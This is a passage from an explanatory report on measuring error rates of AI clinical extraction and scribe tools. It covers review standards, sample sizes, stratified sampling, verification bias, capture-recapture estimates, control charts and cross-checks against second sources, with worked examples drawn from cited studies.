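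The study did not compare the AI notes with notes written by clinicians, so it cannot show whether clinicians would make fewer errors. In a vendor's own evaluation, which Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. A hospital deciding whether to replace manual extraction should have its reviewers audit the manual entries in the same way.

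### The effect of the review standard

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instruction they gave the reviewing models. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate when uncertain or when there was any defensible reason to do so, such as a normal convention of note-writing or a justified clinical inference. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, again under a lenient instruction to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable.

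| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The notes, transcripts and settings were the same in the first and last rows, and only the instruction differed. Claude Opus 5 upheld 9.3% of candidates in the first row and 79.0% in the last. It changed its verdict on 902 candidates, always from rejecting to upholding. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

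The true error rate lies between the strict and lenient rates. The strict rate leaves out errors that many clinicians would care about. The same two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidate errors that the models had rated as highly important but then rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine. The lenient rate, however, includes matters of style and arguable points, and a hospital that counted them all would have to call nearly every note faulty.

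The standard affects comparisons between products as well as totals. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for one product as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the largest ratio between products fell to 1.2, and two of the products swapped ranks.

It also affects which kinds of error seem common. Omissions made up 23% of the upheld errors in this census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier human audits of AI-written notes. This does not show that these scribes leave out less, because the strict models rejected many omissions as unimportant. A model also re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and classified ten as facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor who required drug allergies to be in the allergy section would have counted one recorded elsewhere as missing.

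The error rates vendors find in their own products also vary with the review method. According to Fox and colleagues, the share of notes with a flagged error fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when one vendor's researchers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Another vendor found errors in 24.4% of its notes with an automated reviewer and in 6.2% with clinicians working unaided.

The effect would probably be smaller in an audit of extracted fields, because most fields are plainly right or wrong, whereas the 1,295 candidates were all suspected errors and many were debatable. But extraction also has debatable cases, such as the Brazilian patient who denied having diabetes but took metformin, or the pathology reports that list several tumour diameters. If such cases are common, an error rate means little unless the hospital also reports the standard its reviewers used.

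### Keeping the standard fixed

To compare rates over time, a hospital needs a written standard that reviewers apply in the same way in every audit. For extraction, it should answer at least these questions:

- Is the source a single document or the patient's whole record?
- Does an addendum replace what the body of the report states?
- Is a correct fact in the wrong field an error?
- May the system infer a fact that the text only implies?
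- When is an empty field correct?
- What should a reviewer decide when she is unsure?

Each answer needs a few worked examples, because reviewers can read the same rule differently. The document should have a version number, and the hospital should publish that number with every error rate.

Reviewers' standards can still drift when the document stays the same. Having reviewers recheck some old outputs can detect this. Suppose they find errors in 48 of 400 reports in January (12%) and in 24 of 400 new reports in July (6%). In July, the hospital also mixes in 200 randomly chosen January reports, with the system's original output, without telling the reviewers which they are. The reviewers had found errors in 24 of those 200 in January. If they find errors in about 24 again, the system has probably improved, or the new reports are easier. If they find errors in only about 12, the reviewers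 have become more lenient, which alone could explain the drop from 12% to 6%.

When the hospital has to change its standard for what counts as an error, reviewers apply both the old and new versions to the same set of outputs. The difference between the two error rates shows how much of any later change comes from the new standard.

A hospital that uses AI models as reviewers has to keep the model and its settings fixed, as well as the instruction. An earlier version of the scribe audit, with older models and a smaller set of notes, upheld 37.3% of candidates, compared with 10.5% in the final version. Several things changed between the two versions, so the difference cannot be attributed to the models alone, but a hospital that updated its reviewing model halfway through the year could see a similar shift and mistake it for a change in the system being audited. Fox and colleagues have not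 measured how much their result would vary if they repeated the same audit.

NHS England requires organisations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing their own documentation. If the supplier quotes 2% and the hospital finds 10%, the product may perform worse on the hospital's patients, or the supplier may have counted only major errors. To find out which, the hospital can ask for the supplier's review instructions and apply them to its own sample.

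## How many records to check, and which ones

An audit with a fixed standard can still mislead if the sample is too small or leaves out the records where the system made errors. A hospital can calculate how much it can conclude from a sample if it knows the chance each output had of being selected.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen records and find no errors. If the system gets 1% of records wrong, the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error rate well above 1% is therefore unlikely, but a rate just below 1% is still possible, which would mean nearly 1,000 incorrect records in a database of 100,000.

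The same reasoning gives a rule for any random sample with no errors:

**Upper 95% limit of the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of records checked**

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works for samples of more than 30.

The hospital can also calculate how many records it must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at a given error rate, p. The number is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

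| True error rate | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single error shows that a system makes errors, but estimating the error rate takes a larger sample. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for comparing clinicians' errors with a model's, suggests reviewing about 1,000 cases when a serious outcome occurs in 1% of cases, so that reviewers can expect to see ten. Even then, finding ten errors in 1,000 records gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the error rate.

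If a sample of n records contains a reasonable number of errors, the margin on either side of the estimated error rate p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). At an error rate of 2%, a margin of one percentage point requires about 750 records, and half a point requires about 3,000. When reviewers find no errors, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, so the 3 ÷ n rule applies instead.

The number of records to check depends much less on the size of the database than people often expect. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an audit of software that classified 19,405 research papers. For its sample of 1,000, the paper's correction for the size of the collection narrows the margin of error by less than 3%.

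The sample should also be new to the people who set up the system. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) used 150 discharge summaries to refine the instructions to the model and kept another 150 for a single later check. The study eventually ran the extraction on 331,793 notes. If a hospital found no errors in a sample of 150, up to 2% of its outputs could still be wrong, or about 6,600 in a collection of that size.

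### Errors that come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that each record adds independent information, which is unlikely to hold if staff pick a few clinics and check many records from each. A clinic may use a note template that the system misreads every time, so its tenth record adds little to what reviewers learned from the first nine.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of records from each clinic and ρ measures how alike they are. ρ is 0 if records from one clinic are no more alike than records from different clinics, and 1 if each clinic's records are either all correct or all wrong.

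Suppose the hospital checks ten records from each of 30 clinics and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 300 records give about as much information as 158 independent ones. If the hospital finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.9% instead of 1%. To lower it to 1%, the hospital would need about 570 records, still at ten per clinic.

Drawing 300 records at random from the full list avoids most of this loss, but the sample gives little information about any one clinic. If the hospital has 20 clinics and wants to rule out an error rate above 1% in each, it needs 300 error-free records from every clinic, or 6,000 in total.

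Error rates differ as much between fields as between clinics. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an audit of a language model that extracted 28 kinds of social information, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 entries, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories. The entries came from only 81 notes, so even a category with perfect agreement in the sample could have a true disagreement rate of up to 3.7%, and true agreement in the worst category could be between about 47% and 68%.

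One patient with many records can also distort a sample. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* describes a check for this in a study of whooping cough, where the researchers repeated their calculation with one randomly chosen episode per person and compared the two results. A hospital could do the same when patients have several pathology reports.

### Checking records where the system found nothing

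Reviewers often start with the system's findings because each one gives them something to check. Suppose a system searches 10,000 records for a diagnosis and reports it in 500. Reviewers check 100 of these and find five wrong, so about 475 of the 500 are correct. They also check 100 of the other 9,500 records and find no missed diagnoses.

The second sample is too small to show that the system is excellent. Finding no errors in 100 records is still consistent with an error rate of 3%, which would mean 285 missed patients among the 9,500 records. Sensitivity could then be as low as 475 ÷ (475 + 285), or about 63%. If reviewers checked 1,000 of the 9,500 records and still found no errors, the system would have missed at most about 29 patients, and its sensitivity would be at least about 94%.

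If the hospital checked only the 500 findings, it could not estimate sensitivity. Checking positives more often than negatives causes verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes a test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate both look too high.

A large published validation shows the effect in clinical extraction. Wismüller, DSouza and colleagues (2022), in *Early-stage COVID-19 pandemic observations on pulmonary embolism*, used a rule-based program to detect lung blood clots in CT reports from 13 US health systems. Radiologists at 12 of them each checked 100 reports the program had classified as positive and 100 it had classified as negative. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

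| Program's result | Reports in the study | Reports checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | 2,338 | 1,200 | 38 | 74 |
| No clot | 19,574 | 1,200 | 11 | 179 |

The published sensitivity of 99.1% is the share of clots in the checked sample that the program found. But half of the checked reports were positive, compared with 11% in the study, so each missed clot in the sample represents about 16 in the full set and each correct finding represents about two. After adjusting for this, sensitivity is about 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 96%. The interval is approximate because the calculation combines sites of different sizes.

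The false-alarm rate, by contrast, falls from about 3% in the checked sample to 0.4% in the full set. The program's total count of clots would be off by less than 5%, because false findings offset some of the missed ones. But a hospital using the program to find patients with clots would miss about 180 of them.

One missed case can noticeably change the estimated sensitivity. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes an invented screening study of 500 people. Doctors check 75 of the 100 positive results and find 50 cases of disease. They also check 40 of the 400 negative results and find five. Counting only the checked patients gives a sensitivity of 91%. Scaling both groups up to full size gives 57%, because each case found among the checked negatives then counts as ten.

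| Missed cases among the 40 checked negatives | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published work. In a study of a cervical cancer test, 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination, and the corrected sensitivity was 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The correction is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off when too few negatives are checked.

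Many studies do not check any unflagged records. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* covers 56 studies that compared hospitals' coded data on patient harm with the medical records. In 24 of them, researchers reviewed only the charts that the codes had flagged.

### Sampling some records more heavily

A hospital with limited staff may want to concentrate on records where errors are likely. It can still estimate the overall error rate if it divides the records into groups, or strata, samples each group at random, and notes each record's chance of selection.

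Suppose a hospital registry holds 10,000 pathology reports, of which 1,000 have an addendum. A simple random sample of 400 would include about 40 of these, too few to judge how well the system handles addenda. The hospital instead draws 200 reports with an addendum and 200 without.

| Group | Reports | Checked | Errors found | Each checked report represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
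| Addendum | 1,000 | 200 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| No addendum | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 26 | | 210 |

The raw rate of 6.5% (26 in 400) is far too high because half the sample came from the difficult group. To correct this, staff weight each checked report by the inverse of its chance of selection. A report with an addendum had a one-in-five chance, so it counts as five. The weighted estimate is 210 errors in 10,000, or 2.1%, with a margin of about 1.3 points. A simple random sample of 400 would have had a similar margin but would have revealed much less about reports with addenda.

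The same correction matters when software chooses the groups. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians reviewed 100 AI-drafted replies to patients, half of which an automated check had flagged. That is a good way to test the check, but the share of errors among the 100 would match the error rate of all drafts only if the check flagged half of all drafts.

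The best way to divide the 400 reviews depends on their purpose. Equal numbers are best for comparing the groups. Numbers proportional to group size, 40 and 360 here, make the weights unnecessary. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It makes each group's share of the reviews proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. Here, that means about 106 reviews for the reports with an addendum and 294 for the rest. But this method requires knowing the error rates beforehand, so the hospital has to start with a guess or a small first sample.

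*Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* describes a study that used software to find teenagers' patient-portal accounts where a parent or guardian appeared to be writing the messages. At each of three institutions, the researchers grouped the accounts by number of messages and drew a proportional sample of 200. Two physicians judged every sampled account without seeing the software's result, and the researchers used these judgments to correct their estimate of how many accounts guardians were using.

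For extraction, useful strata include clinic, document type, software version and whether a field is empty. Keywords can help find omissions. In *Identification of hepatic steatosis among persons with and without HIV*, liver specialists reviewed 400 imaging reports that contained words such as "fatty" or "steatosis" and 400 that contained none. Similarly, a hospital could check more of the records that mention a diagnosis the system did not extract. It would still have to sample the remaining records, in case doctors had described the diagnosis in other words.

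Reviewers can also stratify outputs by the model's own confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests this on general exam questions, using five confidence bands with at least 25 outputs in each. Stratifying this way makes the estimate more precise only if low-confidence outputs are wrong more often, but the estimate is valid either way because reviewers also check some high-confidence outputs.

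Very unequal weights are risky. If the hospital checked only 20 of the 9,000 ordinary reports, each would represent 450, and finding one error by chance would add 4.5 percentage points to the estimated rate. A group with no chance of selection cannot contribute to the estimate.

### Why complaints cannot give a rate

Weighting works only if the hospital knows each record's chance of selection, which it does not know for records that someone complained about. If staff investigate 50 complaints and confirm 45 errors, then 90% of those complaints were justified, but that is not the system's error rate.

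Records that experts choose because they look difficult have the same limitation. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a study outside medicine, tested a language model that flagged unsupported statements. Under one set of conditions, two-thirds of its flags in a set of 81 hard cases were correct, compared with 23 of 24 in a representative audit.

A sample assembled for other reasons may not support confidence intervals. *Application of a natural language processing algorithm to early asthma ascertainment* tested software on patients from three earlier studies and omitted confidence intervals because the sampling was haphazard. A narrow interval would have overstated the study's precision.

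Complaints and difficult cases can still contribute to an estimate of the total number of errors if the hospital combines them with another source.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Hospitals can estimate the number of errors with capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch already have marks.

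Suppose reviewers find 40 errors in a set of records, and a second method finds 30 in the same set. Twelve errors are on both lists. The second method found 12 of the 40 errors already known, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all the other errors, its own 30 errors are 30% of the total, so the total is 100:

**Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100**

Together the methods found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so an estimated 42 remain undetected. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that compared two sources of disease notifications, uses a version of the formula that is more accurate for small numbers. In this example, that version gives an estimated total of 97 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 to 129.

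Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell (2007) provide real data to try this on. Their study, *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, compared record review with the reporting system in 1,006 admissions to an NHS hospital. Record review found 303 incidents and the reporting system found 54. Together they found 324 different incidents, so 33 were on both lists. The same formula gives a total of about 490, with a wide interval of about 400 to 590. That total would mean that about 170 incidents were missed by both methods.

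These estimates depend on the two methods being independent, and they usually aren't, because both find the obvious errors. Suppose a database contains 50 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and each method finds 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 errors in all. If the methods are independent within each type, both will find the same 32 obvious errors and one subtle one. The formula then gives 50 × 50 ÷ 33, or about 76 errors, when there are really 150. Together the methods found 67, so the hospital would think about 9 errors remained when there were still 83.

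Estimating obvious and subtle errors separately would solve the problem in principle, but here the estimate for subtle errors would rest on the one subtle error that both sources found. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can test whether any two are related. It found only one study that had used three.

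Independence can also fail in the other direction. If clinicians report mainly wrong entries and an audit of empty fields finds mainly omissions, few errors will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high. In an extreme example, *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) used five methods to find 68 events, and none appeared on more than one list. The basic formula can't give an estimate in that case because it would divide by zero.

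False alarms inflate the estimated total. If 10 of the 40 errors in the first example were correct outputs that a reviewer had misjudged, and none of those was among the 12 shared errors, the estimate should be 75 instead of 100. Staff should confirm every error on both lists and make sure they can tell when two entries describe the same error.

**Drawing one of the two lists from a random sample removes the need to assume that the lists are independent.** The sample must be drawn without regard to the other list, which can be unrepresentative, such as a set of complaints. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls this the anchor stream design.

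Suppose clinicians have reported 60 confirmed errors in 10,000 outputs. The hospital then draws 500 outputs at random. Three are among the 60, and reviewers find errors in five of the other 497. Since 9,940 outputs had no report, the estimated number of unreported errors is 5 ÷ 497 × 9,940, or 100. That brings the estimated total to 160 errors, of which clinicians reported about 38%. With so few errors in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

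The hospital should draw the sample after the reporting period has closed. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) gives this advice for disease testing, because people who know they are in the random sample may change their behaviour. Clinicians who know which records reviewers will check might report more errors in them, or leave the reporting to the reviewers.

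### Watching for a change

A single audit covers only one period, and the error rate may change when a clinic introduces a new template or the supplier updates the model. Few suppliers seem to plan for this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

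The usual tool for repeated audits is a control chart, which plots a result over time with limits for its normal variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that narrower limits detect a change sooner but cause more false alarms.

Suppose a system normally gets 2% of records wrong and reviewers check 200 randomly chosen records each week. They expect four errors a week, with a standard deviation of about two. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, so ten errors in a week would trigger an alarm.

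A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. In this example, staff take the week's errors, subtract five and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it falls below zero. Weekly counts of 7, 8, 6 and 9 would never trigger the first alarm, but they would bring the running total to 2, 5, 6 and then 10. A CUSUM alarm set at 8 would go off in the fourth week.

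The table gives the average time to an alarm for three rules.

| True error rate | Alarm at 10 errors in a week | Alarm at 8 errors in a week | CUSUM alarm at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 134 weeks | 20 weeks | 185 weeks |
| 3% | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 4% | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

Every alarm in the first row is false. A weekly limit of eight detects a rise to 3% much sooner than a limit of ten, but it causes a false alarm about every five months. The CUSUM detects the same rise in eight weeks and has fewer false alarms than either weekly limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends CUSUM for small, gradual changes like this one. When the error rate suddenly doubles, the CUSUM has little advantage over a weekly limit of ten. If the hospital can check only 200 records a month, all these delays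 are in months instead of weeks.

Most published clinical applications monitor prediction models or image analysis. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, applied the approach to a model that predicts blood-culture results. *State of the AI* describes a working radiology programme where software sends daily alerts about technical failures. Staff there review usage, failures and changes in the data every week, partly with control charts.

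Some programmes monitor outputs without checking whether they are correct. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CUSUM charts of how often chest X-ray software reports each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. A rise may mean that the software is reporting a finding too often, and a fall may mean that it is missing cases.

In the same way, a registry could monitor the share of its records that have no T stage. In the Hungarian database, 55% of records had no T stage, so a jump to 70% in the software's output would be worth investigating. This takes little work because nobody has to read the records, but the share can also change because the patients have changed. A steady share is weak evidence of accuracy, since new false findings can offset new omissions.

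**When staff know that something has changed, they should check the affected records right away instead of waiting for the chart.** Suppose one clinic's new template affects 5% of records, and the error rate in those records jumps from 2% to 40%. The overall rate rises only to 3.9%, so detecting the change with a weekly limit of ten would take about four weeks. If reviewers instead check 20 of these records as soon as the clinic starts using the template, they have a 98% chance of finding at least four errors. At the old rate, that many errors would be extremely unlikely.

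A model update may affect every record. If reviewers compared separate samples from the old and new versions, they would need to check about 1,140 outputs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. Running both versions on the same records and reviewing the outputs that differ takes less work. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* uses this method on 1,500 notes to compare a smaller and a larger model. The method does not reveal errors that both versions make, but those errors do not affect the comparison. After the update, the hospital also needs a new normal range for its chart.

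**Stopping a review as soon as the results look good tends to overstate accuracy, because a lucky run can end the review early.** An ordinary confidence interval does not allow for this. In *The Food and Drug Administration Biologics Effectiveness and Safety Initiative*, clinicians reviewed 28 vaccinations that software had extracted from medical records. The researchers stopped there because the confidence interval already put the share of correct findings above 80%. They acknowledged that a more specific estimate would need more cases.

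Zhou and colleagues point out that recalculating an ordinary significance test after every new case will eventually produce a false alarm. They use sequential tests that remain valid however often reviewers check the results and whenever they stop.

In a simple version, the hospital tests whether the error rate is above 2% and suspects it may be 4%. The score starts at 1. Each error doubles it, because an error is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%. Each correct output multiplies it by 0.96 ÷ 0.98, a reduction of about 2%. If the true error rate is 2% or lower, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The score would reach 20 after roughly 380 records if the true rate were 4%, and after about 60 if it were 10%.

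This score is slow to detect a fault that begins late. After 1,000 records at the normal rate, it would typically have fallen to about 0.002, and it would take many errors to raise it again. A CUSUM avoids this by never going below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm. The most effective method that Zhou and colleagues tested divides its starting score among many possible start dates for the fault.

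The method also lets reviewers check more of the suspicious records as the audit proceeds. In the test on social information, an automated auditor learned to focus on the categories where the model did worst. This kind of audit can show that the model performs badly on some sizeable group of records, but not how often it is wrong overall. If the auditor is bad at finding such groups, a pass is weak evidence that there are none.

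## Checks against a second source or a known answer

An audit needs a person to read each sampled record, but software can run a reference check on every record that has a second source for the same fact. If the two values differ, someone still has to find out which is wrong. A match is only weak evidence that the value is correct if both sources could contain the same error.

### Data the hospital already holds

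Laboratory, pharmacy and pathology systems store some facts in fixed fields. If the pathology department keeps a database of stages, software can compare the extracted N0 with the stage recorded there. Such checks can also find omissions. If the pharmacy has dispensed insulin to a patient whose extracted list of illnesses doesn't include diabetes, the system may have missed the diagnosis.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public research database, into tables and compared the tables with MIMIC's coded data.

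| Extracted fact | Compared with | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Patient table | 99.96% |
| Hospital service at discharge | Last service entry | 99.16% |
| Destination after discharge | Admissions table | 96.87% |
| Drugs taken at home | Emergency department's drug list | 74% |
| Discharge diagnoses | Billing codes with similar wording | 45% |
| Main complaint | Emergency triage entry, exact wording | 11% |

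Low agreement with a second source is weak evidence of extraction errors. Three doctors compared a sample of the extracted home drugs with the source text and judged 99.3% correct, yet only 74% matched the emergency department's list, and only 45% did before the researchers converted drug names to ingredients. The two lists can come from different times, and either can be incomplete, so a hospital that counted every mismatch as an extraction error would greatly overestimate the system's error rate.

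This check misses an error if the database has no matching field. MIMIC, for example, has no coded list of discharge drugs and no coded findings from physical examinations. Such gaps are common, since hospitals often extract facts because no database holds them. The check also misses an error that the second source repeats. If a clerk entered the woman's stage in the pathology database before the addendum arrived, both sources would contain N0.

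### Rules for impossible values

A rule checks whether an output could be true. A range rule rejects a score of 35 on a test marked out of 30, and a date rule rejects an operation dated before the patient's birth. A logic rule rejects N0 when the same row records one lymph node with tumour, but it would not catch the error if the system had also taken the node count from the body of the report.

Some rules check the evidence for a value. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes software that extracted 53 kinds of fact from published abstracts on sarcoma, a group of cancers. The model had to support every answer with a quotation from the abstract. This stops a model from inventing its evidence but, as with citations, a genuine quotation can support an outdated cancer stage. The software also logged failed extractions separately from facts that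 the abstract did not mention, so a failure could not be mistaken for a missing fact.

Range and format rules work best on the fields that models already extract most accurately. In Li and colleagues' endometriosis study, the best model got 97.3% of date fields and 92.7% of numeric fields right. Most of the remaining errors in these fields were mechanical, such as a measurement only partly split into its dimensions, and a rule could catch many of them. Accuracy was lower for text fields (80.0%) and categorical fields (77.3%), which made up 157 of the 185 fields. Errors in categorical fields are usually permitted values, so a range or format rule would accept them.

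### Entries that people made

Many registries already employ abstractors, who read records and fill in the registry's fields. A hospital can compare the system's entries with theirs. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a US heart registry, with 232 questions and 25 patients. Two abstractors answered the questions independently, agreed on about 98% and settled the rest by discussion. The model matched their answers exactly in 87% of cases and partly in 2%, was wrong in 9% and declined to answer in 1%.

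Accuracy varied widely by type of question. It was 96% on questions about drugs and events but 62% on questions about when something happened. For the date and time of arrival it was 20%. A triage note, an ambulance handover and a billing record may each give a different time, and the abstractors had to decide which one the registry required. Carta Healthcare conducted the study and its abstractors supplied the reference answers, so the company may have an interest in showing that people do better.

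People do not always agree this well. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports agreement between human readers of 0.68 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, for several kinds of medical report. Where agreement is that low, a mismatch with one person's entry is weak evidence that the software is wrong. The comparison is also much weaker if abstractors correct the software's entries rather than make their own, because they may leave its errors in place.

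Comparing a system's output with a person's works best when the two make different errors. In the endometriosis study, a research assistant and the models extracted the same 185 fields from the same 49 reports, and experts checked the reference answers.

| | Fields correct | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 98.40% | Breaking data-entry rules, such as not splitting a nodule's three dimensions across three fields |
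| Best model | 86.02% | Misreading negation, or matching a term to the wrong category |

Because the assistant rarely misread the medicine and the model rarely got the format wrong, they were unlikely to enter the same wrong value. A disagreement is therefore a good sign that one of them made an error.

The published accuracies give a rough idea of how well this could work. The 49 reports contain 9,065 fields, of which the model got about 1,270 wrong and the assistant about 145. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 20 fields. Comparing the two sets of entries would then reveal over 98% of the model's errors, and a reviewer would have to check about 28 disputed fields per report instead of 185. Li and colleagues do not report how often both were wrong in the same field, and a badly written report could mislead both. Manual extraction takes the time that the software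 was meant to save, so most hospitals could do this only for a sample or for a registry that people already compile.

### Two models that agree

A second language model is a much cheaper check than a person, but it can make the same error as the first. Suppose a hospital runs two models on the invented pathology report. Both extract N0 from "Stage pT3 N0" in the main text and ignore the addendum. The entries match, so nobody checks them. A third model that processes reports in the same way would repeat the error.

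The number of undetected errors depends on how often the models fail on the same reports. Suppose each model gets the N stage wrong in 50 of 1,000 reports. In the right-hand column below, both models miss the same 40 addenda, and each makes ten more errors in reports the other gets right.

| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reports where both are wrong | 2 or 3 | 40 |
| Reports where they disagree | About 95 | 20 |
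| First model's errors that the comparison reveals | 47 or 48 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The models with shared errors agree on 98% of reports, and the others agree on about 90%. A manager who judged the system by its agreement rate would prefer the pair that leaves more errors undetected.

Language models share errors. They may learn from similar text, and some are versions of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For two related Llama models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so using two of the best models does not guarantee an independent check.

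Models can also agree closely with one another while having mediocre accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions. Their kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

Asking each model several times may not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, found that models from two companies gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. None of these three studies used patient records, so two extraction models could share a higher or lower proportion of their errors.

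A different kind of program may be a better second source. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) measured agreement with radiologists' annotations of how narrow patients' blood vessels were. A program that searched for fixed text patterns scored 0.946, and a Llama model scored 0.974. Such a program is accurate enough to be useful and will probably misread different sentences than a language model would, but it could still make the same addendum error if it took the first stage it found.

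### The same question in different words

A hospital can also check a single model for inconsistency by asking it the same question in different words, for example "Has the cancer reached the lymph nodes?" and "Is there lymph node involvement?" *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer care. The models were given each patient's whole record, as a chart-search tool might be, but the answers were categories or numbers, so the task was close to extraction.

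The best model, Llama 3.1-70B, was 95.3% accurate with the original wording and 94.2% with the new one. Its answers to the two wordings had the same meaning 97.3% of the time. In 38 pairs, automatic scoring marked one answer right and the other wrong. An oncologist confirmed 35 of these, and in 16 (0.96% of all questions) the wrong answer was a clinically significant error. In those 16 cases, a clinician could have received a correct answer or a potentially harmful one depending only on how she phrased the question.

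Rewording the question needs no second source, so it can reveal errors in facts that no database holds, but it misses most errors. With the original wording, automatic scoring marked 78 answers wrong. The published rates imply that rewording produced the same wrong answer in about 60 of these cases, so the check would have exposed only about one in five of the errors.

The Finnish models may also have been more consistent than a deployed tool would be. The prompts listed the possible answers, which Saukkoriipi and colleagues acknowledge may have made the models' answers more alike. The test also excluded questions where the oncologist who wrote the reference answers gave a different answer two months later. She repeated 87.4% of her answers, and the excluded questions were probably harder than average.

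### Events that contradict an extracted fact

Later events can expose an error that no earlier source could reveal. Software can flag a record if the registry lists no cancer but the pharmacy later dispenses chemotherapy, or if a patient recorded as dead attends a clinic. Such checks can even catch a pathology report filed under the wrong patient, for example when the extracted row records the removal of part of a patient's bowel but a later colonoscopy shows the whole bowel intact.

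The check is slow, and it fails for patients who move away or have no further relevant care. An extraction error can also prevent the event that would have exposed it. In the invented example, chemotherapy would contradict the N0, but if the oncologist relies on the N0 and doesn't offer chemotherapy, the later record will be consistent with the error.

A contradiction may also reflect a real difference, because diseases progress and two tests can disagree. In the study of narrowed blood vessels, the models' agreement was 0.96 to 0.97 with the radiologists' annotations but only 0.41 to 0.45 with a separate examination of patients' vessels. The two comparisons used different groups of patients, but the gap is so large that most of the contradictions probably came from the examinations rather than the extraction.

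### Settling a mismatch

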